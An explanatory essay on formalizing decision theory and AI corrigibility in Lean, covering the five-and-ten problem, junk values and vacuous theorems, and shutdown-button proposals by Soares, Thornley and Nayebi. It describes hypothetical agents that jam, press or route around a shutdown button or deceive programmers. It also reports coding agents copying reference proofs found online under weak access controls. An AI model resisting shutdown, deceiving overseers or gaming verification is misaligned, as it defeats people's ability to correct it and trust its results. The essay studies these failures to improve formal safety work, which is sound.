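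## The five-and-ten problem, and theorems that are true for the wrong reason

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant use this five-and-ten problem to show how a standard way of evaluating actions fails when an agent knows its own behaviour, as an embedded agent may.

The standard way to choose an action is to compare the expected payoffs conditional on each action. The probability of B given A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of A. If the agent is sure that it will take the five, the probability that it takes the ten is 0, so the probability of any payoff given that it takes the ten is 0/0. This is undefined on paper, but the calculation continues in Lean because division there always returns a value.

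### What the untaken ten is worth

A measure assigns a size to each event, and a probability measure gives size 1 to the event that anything happens at all. Mathlib's *Conditional Probability* defines conditioning a measure μ on an event s as

$$\mu[\,\cdot\mid s\,]=(\mu\,s)^{-1}\cdot\mu|_s$$

where $\mu|_s$ ignores everything outside s. These sizes are extended non-negative reals, which are the non-negative real numbers plus infinity. If s has probability 0, its inverse is infinity and $\mu|_s$ is zero everywhere. Infinity times 0 is 0 in Mathlib, so the result is the zero measure, which gives every event size 0. Even the probability of taking the ten, given that the agent takes the ten, is then 0.

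The following formalization of the problem comes from no published source:

```lean
open MeasureTheory
variable {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω]

noncomputable def value (μ : Measure Ω) (u : Ω → ℝ) (a : Set Ω) : ℝ :=
  ∫ ω, u ω ∂(ProbabilityTheory.cond μ a)

theorem untaken (μ : Measure Ω) (u : Ω → ℝ) {a : Set Ω}
    (h : μ a = 0) : value μ u a = 0 := by
  rw [value, ProbabilityTheory.cond_eq_zero_of_meas_eq_zero h,
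    integral_zero_measure]

theorem five_wins (μ : Measure Ω) (u : Ω → ℝ) {five ten : Set Ω}
    (h5 : value μ u five = 5) (h10 : μ ten = 0) :
    value μ u ten < value μ u five := by
  rw [untaken μ u h10, h5]
  norm_num
```

`Ω` is the set of ways the world might be, `u` gives the payoff in each, and an action is the set of worlds where the agent takes it. `value` is the expected payoff conditional on an action. `untaken` states that every action of probability 0 has value 0. `five_wins` states that if the five is worth 5 and the agent never takes the ten, then the ten is worth less than the five. The proof of `five_wins` doesn't use the ten's payoff, so the theorem would hold even if the ten paid a million dollars.

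Now suppose that the agent has to pay a fine of five or ten dollars instead:

| Payoffs of "five" and "ten" | The agent's belief | Value of five | Value of ten | Apparent best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | sure of five | 5 | 0 | five |
| 5 and 10 | sure of ten | 0 | 10 | ten |
| 5 and 10 | either is possible | 5 | 10 | ten |
| −5 and −10 | sure of five | −5 | 0 | ten |
| −5 and −10 | sure of ten | 0 | −10 | five |
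| −15 and −10 | sure of five | −15 | 0 | ten |

When payoffs are positive, whichever action the agent is certain it will take looks better than the other, but when payoffs are fines, that action looks worse. A theorem might assume that the agent is certain of its action and that this action has the highest value. With positive payoffs, either action satisfies both assumptions, even the absurd choice. With fines, neither action does, so the theorem is vacuous.

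The last row is the original problem with 20 subtracted from both payoffs. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff shouldn't affect a decision, but here it changes the apparent best action from five to ten. This happens because the genuine value falls by 20 while the junk value stays at 0.

If the agent gives taking the ten any positive probability, it values the ten correctly. One remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability. Demski and Garrabrant explain why this isn't enough. Suppose an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The value of going right is then well defined, but it is low because the agent would be malfunctioning, which is a bad reason to go left. Deliberate exploration avoids this, but what an agent learns from a rare experiment may not hold for a consistent policy.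 An applicant for a job as a security guard may find stealing profitable as a rare, unpredictable experiment, but an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code would not hire an applicant with a policy of stealing.

### Why Lean gives every operation a value

In *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, Paulson (2021) defends the convention that x/0 = 0. With this convention, many laws, such as (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z, hold unconditionally, although x/x = 1 still requires x to be non-zero. The definition is also conservative, meaning that it can't affect the truth of a theorem that doesn't mention division. Theorems about division are still correct, but the operation they describe is slightly unusual.

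Mathlib's conditional probability has the same advantage. For a finite measure, the probability of B given A, times the probability of A, equals the probability of both. Neither this identity nor Bayes' theorem requires a proof that A has positive probability.

Where no natural default exists, the value can be arbitrary. Paulson describes a number α defined as "the natural number less than 0". We know nothing about α except trivialities such as α < α + 1. But it equals "the smallest even prime greater than 2", because no number satisfies either description. This is the lemma `same_pick` from the section on classical choice, where it let two strangers coordinate.

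In a December 2025 thread on the Lean community's chat server, *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, Boldt (2025) asked whether the benefits outweigh the risk of misreading theorems. Experienced users replied that they do. One of them, Loreaux, suggested trying to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with a version of division that demands a non-zero divisor, which means proving that 3, 5 and the sum aren't zero before the expression makes sense. Mehta added that Lean still rejects the usual fake proofs of 1 = 0, because at some point they apply a law of division whose condition fails. The risk is that someone correctly proves a dubious statement.

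The Riemann zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib's definition assigns it ½(γ − log 4π) there, about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. Hanson pointed out that if this junk value had happened to be 0, some innocent-looking statements of the Riemann hypothesis would have been trivially false. Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis explicitly excludes 1.

Boldt's other example is the rule for changing variables in an integral, which Mathlib states without assuming that the integrals exist. He worried that one integral might be 0 because it doesn't exist, while the other exists and equals 0. Gouëzel replied that a neighbouring theorem rules this out by proving that one integral exists exactly when the other does.

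These defences are convincing for equations, where junk on one side usually matches junk on the other. Agents are a harder case because they compare values. An agent that picks the largest of several numbers may pick a junk value over the genuine ones, since no matching junk value cancels it.

Paulson also reviews alternatives. Division can take a third argument, a proof that the divisor isn't zero, as in de Bruijn's early system AUTOMATH. PVS, another proof assistant, gives non-zero numbers their own type and generates conditions to prove for every statement that uses them. In a free logic, one can reason directly about whether an expression is defined, but x = x fails when x is undefined.

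MPI-SWS's *Library probsa.probability.conditional*, written for Rocq, takes the first approach and requires evidence that the conditioning event has positive probability. With that definition nobody could state `five_wins`, because the value of the ten wouldn't type-check. This prevents the mistake but doesn't specify how the agent should evaluate an action it knows it won't take.

### A reward at every step, forever

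Infinite sums have the same problem. Mathlib's sum of an infinite series of real numbers is 0 when the series doesn't converge:

```lean
theorem forever : ∑' _ : ℕ, (1 : ℝ) = 0 :=
  tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable fun h => by
    simpa using h.tendsto_atTop_zero

theorem once : ∑' n : ℕ, (if n = 0 then (1 : ℝ) else 0) = 1 := by
  simp
```

`forever` is the total reward from receiving 1 at every step, and `once` is the total from receiving 1 only at step 0. This example is not from any published source either. An agent that maximizes total reward would prefer the single reward. If the rewards were −1 instead, it would prefer endless punishment, which totals 0, to a single punishment, which totals −1.

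Discounting avoids the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has the sum 10, and in general the sum is 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In Lean the formula also holds when γ is 1, because Lean defines both the divergent sum and 1/0 as 0. Someone could therefore prove the formula for all γ from 0 to 1 *inclusive*, and the theorem would be true, but they would get no warning that the case γ = 1 is meaningless.

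Rewards can also be extended non-negative reals. Mathlib's *Infinite sums in extended nonnegative reals* shows that every series of them has a sum, which is the least upper bound of its finite sums. Mathlib's *Infinite sums of ENNReal and Set.encard* shows that a sum of ones equals the number of terms, so a reward of 1 forever has infinite total value, which is more than that of a single reward.

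This fixes the comparison but leaves the agent unable to rank some other rewards. A reward of 2 at every step also has infinite value, and so does a reward of 1 that starts only after a thousand years, so the agent is indifferent between them. Such ties are common when rewards go on forever. The numbers also can't be negative, so they can't represent punishments.

### An agent that proves the ten is worthless

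The five-and-ten problem also affects agents that never divide anything. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for proofs of sentences of the form

$$(A=5\to U=x)\ \wedge\ (A=10\to U=y)$$

where A is the agent's action, U is the payoff, and x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x > y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The environment simply pays out whichever bill the agent takes, and both programs can refer to each other's code.

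One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten. But if it searches for long enough, it takes the five. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0, and suppose that P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the five and gets 5. The second half is true because A = 10 is false, and a false statement implies anything. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. (A search with a limit needs the bounded version of the theorem.)

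The step that goes wrong is easy to reproduce in Lean:

```lean
theorem spurious (A U : ℕ) (hA : A = 5) (hU : U = A) :
    (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0) :=
  ⟨fun _ => by omega, fun _ => by omega⟩
```

The theorem is that if the agent takes the five and the payoff equals the bill taken, then P holds. It would also be true with 1,000 in place of 0. DIMCID, a program that defects against everyone (see the section on short proofs), fails for the same reason.

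The agent above is biased, because it takes the five whenever it finds a suitable proof. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the action with the better proven outcome. In this simple environment it would take the ten, since it is easy to prove that taking the five yields five and taking the ten yields ten. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and hardly get longer as the environment becomes more complicated. If we replace the environment with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the shortest proof is a spurious one that bypasses the complications. Uncertainty doesn't reliably help either, because an agent that is 95% sure of being in this situation can reason the same way about the 95% case.

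The agent proves a vacuous theorem about itself, "If I take the ten, I get nothing." People who formalize agents can also make their own theorems vacuous through the assumptions they choose.

### An agent that predicts every environment

Here is a description of an ideal predictor that looks reasonable line by line. The example comes from no published source.

```lean
open Nat.Partrec (Code)

structure Seer where
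  predict    : Code → ℕ → ℕ
  computable : Computable₂ predict
  right      : ∀ c n x, x ∈ c.eval n → predict c n = x

theorem no_seer (S : Seer) : False := by
  obtain ⟨c, hc⟩ := Code.fixed_point₂
    (Computable.succ.comp₂ S.computable).partrec₂
  have h := S.right c 0 (S.predict c 0 + 1) (by simp [hc])
  omega

theorem seer_rich (reward : Seer → ℕ) (S : Seer) :
    reward S = 100 := (no_seer S).elim

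theorem seer_poor (reward : Seer → ℕ) (S : Seer) :
    reward S = 0 := (no_seer S).elim
```

A `Seer` takes an environment's code and a history (represented by a number) and predicts the environment's output. The field `computable` requires that some program compute the predictions. The field `right` requires that the prediction match the environment's output whenever it produces one.

`no_seer` states that no seer exists. The proof is a version of Putnam's diagonal argument. By Kleene's theorem, some environment `c` always outputs one more than the seer predicts for it. The remaining two theorems use this contradiction to prove that, for any reward function, every seer earns a reward of 100 and every seer earns 0.

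Each requirement can be met on its own. The constant function 0 is computable, and classical choice gives a predictor that is always right if we don't require it to be a program. Meeting both is impossible, because environments could then call the agent that is predicting them.

Demski and Garrabrant compare this situation to mapping a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to disprove it. Learning theorists often assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which may be unrealistic but is usually consistent. In games, where the environment contains other agents who also predict, this assumption may be contradictory. The deterministic reflective oracle in the previous section was an assumption of this kind.

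### What mechanical checks can find

The most direct check is to construct an instance that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Anyone who tried to construct a `Seer` would fail. But an instance can be too trivial to be reassuring. Suppose we weaken `right` so that it covers only environments in some class K. If K is empty, the constant predictor 0 satisfies the new definition. This proves that the assumptions aren't contradictory in general, but they might still be contradictory for every K that anyone cares about. The instance should therefore be one that the theory is supposed to describe.

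For a definition that is meant to be restrictive, one should also exhibit something that *fails* it, as Ondras did for `TrustedOracle`.

A second check is to try to refute the assumptions, or to prove the theorem with its conclusion negated. If both versions of a theorem are provable, as `seer_rich` and `seer_poor` are in effect, nothing satisfies the assumptions. Automated provers make this easy to try. An unsuccessful attempt is only weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent, because a contradiction may be hard to find, and finding this one required Kleene's theorem.

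Neither check catches `five_wins`, because there are agents that are sure to take the five, and the negated theorem is false. The problem is in what `value` returns for an untaken action, which a test for contradictions can't detect.

A third check is the `#print axioms` command. As with `TrustedOracle`, it doesn't list hypotheses, so it shows no problem with `no_seer` or the two theorems about rewards.

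The fourth is to compare a finished theorem with a trusted copy of its statement. This matters most when somebody else, or an AI system, has written the proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives an example. In Mathlib, `IsGreatest` means that an element belongs to a set and that no member of the set exceeds it. A submission could redefine `IsGreatest` to require only membership. The theorem's text would look unchanged, but "this action has the greatest value" would be true of every available action.

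It is therefore necessary to compare the definitions behind the text as well as the text itself. A tool called Comparator does this. As Lwin uses it, it checks that everything the statement refers to matches the trusted version, inspects the axioms, and runs the proof through both Lean's kernel and an independent one. It doesn't check whether the trusted statement is right, so it would pass `seer_rich` if somebody had put that in the trusted file.

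### 55 axioms and no unfinished proofs

In Lean, `sorry` marks a gap in a proof, so a project with no `sorry` has no unfinished proofs. The Agent Manifesto Project formalizes principles for AI agents that work under human authority, and reports 55 axioms, 488 theorems and 0 uses of `sorry`.

The last number is less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone can eliminate every `sorry` by declaring the missing statements as axioms, which need no proof. Lean doesn't check whether the 55 axioms are consistent with each other. If they aren't, any statement can be proved from them, so proving the 488 theorems from them doesn't show that any of the theorems are true.

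Many of the things the axioms describe are opaque constants, which have a type but no usable definition. For example, `trustLevel` and `riskExposure` each assign a number to an agent in a given state of the world, but nothing in Lean connects these numbers to trust or risk. A theorem about them can only state what already follows from the axioms.

Some definitions also impose no restriction. One is the requirement that when a high-priority document changes, people review the documents that depend on it:

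```lean
def coherenceRequirement (high low : Structure) : Prop :=
  structureDependsOn low high →
  high.lastModifiedAt > low.lastModifiedAt →
  True
```

In words, if `low` depends on `high`, and `high` changed more recently, then `True`. The project's comment on the last line is that a review is needed, but `True` always holds, so every pair of documents meets the requirement whether or not anybody reviews anything. Trying to find two documents that violate the requirement would reveal this problem, but listing axioms wouldn't.

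Another definition, `SelfGoverning`, is meant to ensure that the project's rules apply to the rules themselves, but every type satisfies it. The definition requires a proof that each kind of update is one of three kinds, which is trivial because there are only three. It also requires a relation between the type's elements and the kinds of update, but any relation will do, including one that never holds.

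The project has replaced some of its axioms, such as the limit on an agent's working memory, which is now part of a type whose elements must have a positive capacity and can't exceed it. The same method would work for the opaque constants. One could make them and their axioms fields of a structure, as in `Seer`, and then construct an instance. That would show that the axioms are consistent (assuming Lean is), but not that they describe trust or risk.

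### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems can now prove formal statements so reliably that the statement is often the part most likely to be wrong. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) used one AI system to solve an open problem in commutative algebra and another to formalize the solution in Lean, with essentially no human help. They note that once such a proof compiles, only the main statement and its definitions still need checking. Their formalization also passed Comparator.

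Lwin measured several other ways a reported success can be misleading. He tested coding agents on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs about software from public repositories. Claude Code with the model Opus 5, at a high effort setting, solved all 100 by the benchmark's rules, but only 89 of these proofs used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. With Lwin's own framework, which adds search tools and a separate AI reviewer, the same model again solved all 100, and 96 of the proofs met the stricter axiom requirement.

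The agents did not cause the difference, since Lwin found no forbidden axiom that an agent had introduced itself. In twelve of the tasks, a proof can inherit a forbidden axiom from lemmas already in the repository. In six of these tasks, the lemmas depend on unfinished proofs, and in the other six, on axioms that rely on Lean's compiler instead of its kernel. A benchmark that counted only compiled proofs would not have distinguished proofs that use forbidden axioms from proofs that don't.

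Some agents solved an easier problem than Lwin intended. In runs with weak access controls, they found the reference solutions in other folders or online and submitted proofs that were 99 to 100% identical to them. In 5 of 97 cases, the proof stored on disk differed from the one the agent had submitted. Lwin now blocks network access and gives each submission a digital fingerprint to ensure that the file under review is the one the kernel checked.

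The framework's reviewer starts without access to the first agent's transcript. It looks for weakened statements, redefined names, unsupported assumptions and vacuous constructions. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 formalized competition problems, 662 of the accepted proofs passed review in the first round and the other ten in the second. Those ten may not all have had misstated theorems, because a reviewer can reject a proof for other reasons. Lwin acknowledges that the reviewer belongs to the same family of models as the prover, so both might overlook the same mistake.

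None of these figures measures how often the original formal statement is wrong, because Lwin's protocol freezes the statement before the agent starts. A prover helps find only some of those errors. If a misstatement makes a theorem false, no proof exists and somebody will eventually ask why, so Lwin examines suspected false statements separately. If a misstatement makes the theorem easier to prove, the prover just finishes sooner, as Claude did with Coquand's early specification of Gödel's second theorem.

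## Corrigibility, and how to test a formal definition against its informal meaning

An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. Proving in Lean that an agent is corrigible requires a formal definition of the word, but the kernel would accept even a definition that every agent satisfies.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives four informal requirements for a corrigible agent. It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

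Most of their paper concerns a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They want a utility function *U* that meets five desiderata:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent this.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
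5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes its normal utility function, $U_N$.

### Five agents that pass the first test

Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps. The agent acts, then observes whether someone has pressed the button, then acts again. Here is the model in Lean, with five agents. (The Lean code in this section comes from no published source, and neither do the numerical examples unless the text names one.)

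```lean
inductive Start where
  | work | block | press | build

inductive Finish where
  | work | shutdown

structure Agent where
  first : Start
  last  : Bool → Finish

def Obedient (A : Agent) : Prop := A.last true = .shutdown

def obey : Bool → Finish
  | true  => .shutdown
  | false => .work

def worker  : Agent := ⟨.work, obey⟩
def quitter : Agent := ⟨.work, fun _ => .shutdown⟩
def blocker : Agent := ⟨.block, obey⟩
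def presser : Agent := ⟨.press, obey⟩
def builder : Agent := ⟨.build, obey⟩
```

The obvious first definition, `Obedient`, requires the agent's last action to be shutting down if someone presses the button. `worker` does its job and shuts down if someone presses the button. `quitter` shuts down whether or not anyone presses it. `blocker` starts by jamming the button, `presser` starts by pressing it, and `builder` starts by building a second machine that ignores it.

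All five are `Obedient`. The definition rejects only agents that see a pressed button and don't shut down. A version that covered only actual runs ("whenever someone presses the button, the agent shuts down") would be weaker still, because an agent that always jams the button would satisfy it vacuously, even if it would have ignored a press.

Soares and colleagues' first test for shutdown also checks only the last action. They later drop it because the original hardware might shut down while a successor keeps running.

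### A button that no action can reach

The natural repair is to add "and the agent never disables the button". In a typical model of an agent outside its environment, this adds nothing:

```lean
structure World where
  buttonWorks : Bool
  output      : ℕ

def step (w : World) (a : ℕ) : World :=
  { w with output := w.output + a }

theorem never_disables (w : World) (a : ℕ) :
    (step w a).buttonWorks = w.buttonWorks := rfl
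```

A world records whether the button works and how much the agent has produced. An action is a number, and `step` adds it to the output. The theorem states that no action changes whether the button works, and Lean proves it by unfolding the definition. No agent disables the button because the action type contains no action that could disable it.

The same problem arises with the agent's own code. If the policy is a Lean function outside the world, no event in the world can alter it, so "the agent never removes its shutdown routine" is true of every policy. Both theorems are correct, but they hold because of the model's types, not because of any agent's restraint. Trying to write a counterexample exposes the problem, because `blocker` can't be written in this model.

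We can repair this by storing the agent's code in the world and letting actions overwrite it. The next action then comes from running whatever code is there, so we need an evaluator and have to allow for programs that never halt. We also have to decide whether a machine with overwritten code is still the same agent.

A model may also include some of the ways an agent could interfere with its shutdown button and omit others. Soares and colleagues mention jamming the button, disabling the shutdown code, and talking the programmers out of pressing the button. If the model includes only the first two, an agent that uses the third can still satisfy the formal definition of corrigibility.

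### What each repair costs

Once actions can affect the button, we can require that the agent's first action give the same probability of a press as ordinary work would. This requirement rejects `blocker` and `presser`, but we must choose what counts as ordinary work, and it also rejects some innocent agents. For example, Soares and colleagues describe an agent that takes extra care to make a subagent corrigible, and this care reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button.

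The requirement is also too weak. Suppose the programmers press the button whenever a fault light comes on, which happens half the time. An agent could rewire the button so that a coin toss determines whether it is pressed. The overall probability of a press is still one half, but the programmers no longer control the button. To exclude this agent, we have to compare the probabilities in each circumstance separately, which means listing the circumstances.

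To exclude `builder`, the definition must cover whatever the agent builds. We could store the successor inside its builder as another element of the type `Agent`, but then no agent could build a copy of itself. Codes can, by Kleene's theorem. If agents are codes, we can say that an agent is corrigible if it is obedient and everything it builds is corrigible:

```lean
inductive Corr (ok : ℕ → Prop) (builds : ℕ → ℕ → Prop) : ℕ → Prop
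  | mk (c : ℕ) : ok c → (∀ d, builds c d → Corr ok builds d) →
      Corr ok builds c

theorem no_copiers {ok : ℕ → Prop} {builds : ℕ → ℕ → Prop} {c : ℕ}
    (h : Corr ok builds c) : ¬ builds c c := by
  induction h with
  | mk c _ _ ih => intro hc; exact ih c hc hc
```

Here numbers stand for codes, `ok c` means that `c` is obedient, and `builds c d` means that `c` builds `d`. By the theorem, an agent that builds a copy of itself is not corrigible, even if it is obedient. This is an artefact of the inductive definition, which requires a proof that the copy is corrigible before the original can be proved corrigible. A better definition requires every machine the agent leads to, after any number of generations, to be obedient. Obedient agents that copy themselves meet this definition, but it covers a family of machines that may never end.

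`quitter` has passed every test so far. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent, which is fairly safe but not very useful. The fifth desideratum excludes it, by requiring work when nobody presses the button. The table shows the effect of adding the requirements one at a time:

| Agent | Shuts down if someone presses | Also leaves the button alone | Also builds only obedient machines | Also works if nobody presses |
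|---|---|---|---|---|
| `worker` | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `quitter` | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| `blocker` | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| `presser` | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| `builder` | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The last two requirements are in tension. Soares and colleagues ask how much effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. "As much as possible" is a bad answer because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

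### Compensating an agent for being shut down

The definitions so far describe behaviour, but the desiderata describe incentives. Soares and colleagues look for a utility function that creates those incentives. Their first attempt uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and gives a fixed utility *c* for shutting down if somebody does.

Suppose that ordinary work is worth 10, that the agent gets *c* if the programmers press the button, and that they press it half the time. The agent can deceive them so that they press it only a tenth of the time, but this reduces the value of its work to 9. Honesty is worth 5 + 0.5*c* and deception 8.1 + 0.1*c*, so the agent deceives them if *c* is below 7.75. If it can instead raise the probability to nine tenths, with the same reduction, it does so when *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds always exist, and suggest setting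 *c* to the most that ordinary work could yield.

A fixed payment stops working once the agent's prospects change, for example if it wins a lottery. Utility indifference, a technique due to Armstrong, adjusts the payment to the agent's first action $a_1$. If $U_S$ is a utility function that rewards shutting down, the agent gets $U_S+f(a_1)$ after a press, where

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1]$$

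The expected utility is then the same with or without a press. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down on request and would not give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like a $U_N$-maximizer that believes nobody will press it.

That belief causes two failures. First, the agent won't make even the smallest sacrifice to keep its machines responsive to the button. If it writes software for heavy construction machinery, it omits the shutdown routine whenever this saves any effort. Arbital's *Utility indifference* instead calls for an AI that wants to preserve the switch even when it could modify itself.

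Second, the agent presses the button to avoid bad news. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because if the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads.

Formalizing the definition in Lean would introduce another failure. If the agent's first action makes a press certain, the first expectation in $f$ is conditional on no press, which has probability 0, and Mathlib's definition of conditional probability makes that expectation 0. An agent whose ordinary payoffs are all negative would therefore press its own button.

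Later proposals state more of their assumptions about the environment. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proves that a safety layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", where it also gives the agent an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that accept updates at any time. It warns that a goal may not be optimal by its own standards if the environment's behaviour depends on the agent's goal. This dependence can easily arise when the environment reads the agent's code.

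### Agents that don't care how long they run

In a 2024 paper on the shutdown problem, Thornley expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents who meet them are "shutdownable", and a way to train such agents. One of his theorems shows why this is hard. If an agent can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it, then it reliably prevents a press when it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably causes a press when it prefers what it expects after one.

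The theorem has six assumptions. Most are familiar principles of rational choice, such as transitive preferences. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that nobody in this model asks the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to. If histories include a request, the agent may learn from it that carrying on is dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes is no longer indifferent to tampering. Thorstad grants that an agent might ignore or badly misjudge human preferences, but says this claim needs a separate argument.

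Soares and colleagues had already doubted that learning from people is enough to make an agent corrigible. Their example is an agent that maximizes human satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies people. It would study which drugs satisfy people most, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

In a formalization, Thorstad's objection concerns the type of histories. If that type cannot represent a request, nobody can use it to state that an agent shuts down when asked.

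Thornley's theorem doesn't cover an agent with no preference either way. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent may prefer one five-step history to another, but has no preference between a two-step history and a five-step one. A common encoding rules it out:

```lean
theorem post_flat {H : Type} (len : H → ℕ) (u : H → ℝ)
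    (post : ∀ h k, len h ≠ len k → u h = u k)
    (h k m : H) (hm : len h ≠ len m) (km : len k ≠ len m) :
    u h = u k :=
  (post h m hm).trans (post k m km).symm
```

The utility function `u` gives each history a number, so "no preference" has to mean equal numbers. The theorem states that any two histories that both differ in length from a third are equally good. Two five-step histories both differ in length from a two-step one, so this agent can't prefer one to the other. The encoding has to represent preferences as a relation instead, which can leave two histories unranked.

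Cullen and colleagues score a policy π on two measures. Neutrality is highest when the policy makes all available lengths equally likely. If *C* is the number of coins the agent collects and *L* is the length of the history, the other measure is

$$\mathrm{Usefulness}(\pi)=\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l\mid\pi)\,\frac{E_\pi(C\mid L=l)}{E_{\pi^*_l}(C\mid L=l)}$$

where $\pi^*_l$ is the best policy for length *l*. Their agents scored close to the maximum on both in small grid worlds.

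Suppose the best policy collects 1 coin in two steps and 100 coins in five. An agent that always takes two steps gets 1 coin, one that always takes five gets 100, and one that chooses each length half the time gets 50.5 on average. All three can have a Usefulness of 1. Thorstad argues that this sacrifices performance whenever more time would do good. He also notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

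The formula is also undefined when no coin is within reach in the short game, because the fraction for that length is then 0/0. Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0, so an agent would raise its Usefulness by delaying shutdown.

### Five utilities in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate utilities and weights them so that safety comes before the task. From highest weight to lowest, they reward waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

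The setting comes from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), in which the human and the assistant may each have private information. In Nayebi's version, the assistant can act at once, wait for the human to reply ON or OFF, or switch itself off. His first theorem is that, with suitable weights, every optimal assistant waits, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task within those limits. The term with the largest weight is +1 for waiting and −1 for any other move, so the proof mainly consists of checking that the other terms can't outweigh it.

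The off-switch utility is trivial as defined. Let $f(S,w(a),\mathrm{OFF})$ be the state that results if the assistant waits in state *S* and the human replies OFF. Nayebi calls the switch functional in *S* if this state belongs to the set of shutdown states, which he defines as

$$\mathcal S_{\mathrm{sd}}=\{f(S,\mathrm{OFF},\varnothing),\ f(S,w(a),\mathrm{OFF})\mid S\in\mathcal S\}$$

The set contains that state by definition, whatever *S* is:

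```lean
theorem always_functional {S : Type} (quit waitOff : S → S) (s : S) :
    waitOff s ∈ Set.range quit ∪ Set.range waitOff :=
  Or.inr ⟨s, rfl⟩
```

`quit` and `waitOff` give the states that follow when the assistant switches itself off and when the human replies OFF. The theorem states that `waitOff s` is always a shutdown state. The switch therefore counts as functional even if the assistant has cut its wires and the reply has no effect. The second utility, which penalizes changes in whether the switch works, is 0 for every agent, including one that Nayebi describes as destroying access to the switch.

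The first theorem still holds, because it follows from the reward for waiting. One repair is to define the shutdown states independently, for example as states in which the assistant's processor isn't running. The theorem would then need the further assumption that actions the human approves don't break the switch.

Nayebi also defines corrigibility over many rounds. One condition is that the game enters the shutdown state if either player chooses OFF. The rules of the game already guarantee this, so every agent meets the condition, including one that never waits for a reply and so never lets the human choose. Another condition forbids the agent from disabling, hiding or pressing the switch, but the rules don't define these actions. A third requires everything the agent spawns to meet the same conditions. This requirement avoids the problem with self-copying agents because the number of rounds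 is finite.

The theorem for many rounds bounds the probability of a failure, but it has a demanding assumption. Let $\alpha_1>\dots>\alpha_5$ be the five weights, γ the discount factor, and *B* the largest possible task utility. The theorem assumes that three safety margins all exceed

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

One of the margins is at most $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so a reward loses more than 8/9 of its value with each round. Nayebi believes that γ can be as high as 1/3 in some cases, and proposes clipping rewards when γ is higher. Clipping the task reward wouldn't help, since the four safety weights alone require γ to be below 1/9. The theorem is vacuous for ordinary discount factors such as 0.9.

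### Why no program can audit every agent

Nayebi then asks whether an auditor could check agents that somebody has tampered with. EVERBAD is the set of encoded agent-environment pairs in which the agent has some chance of ever violating corrigibility. No program decides membership in this set, because for any program *P*, one can build an agent that runs *P* and does something forbidden if *P* halts. An auditor that worked for every agent would therefore solve the halting problem.

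Here is a simplified version, in which action 1 disables the button:

```lean
open Nat.Partrec (Code)

def everBad : Set Code := {c | ∃ h, 1 ∈ c.eval h}

theorem no_auditor : ¬ ComputablePred fun c => c ∈ everBad := by
  intro H
  rcases (ComputablePred.rice₂ everBad
    fun c d e => by simp [everBad, e]).1 H with h | h
  · have bad : Code.const 1 ∈ everBad := ⟨0, by simp⟩
    simp [h] at bad
  · have good : Code.const 0 ∈ everBad := by simp [h]
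    obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := good
    simp at hn
```

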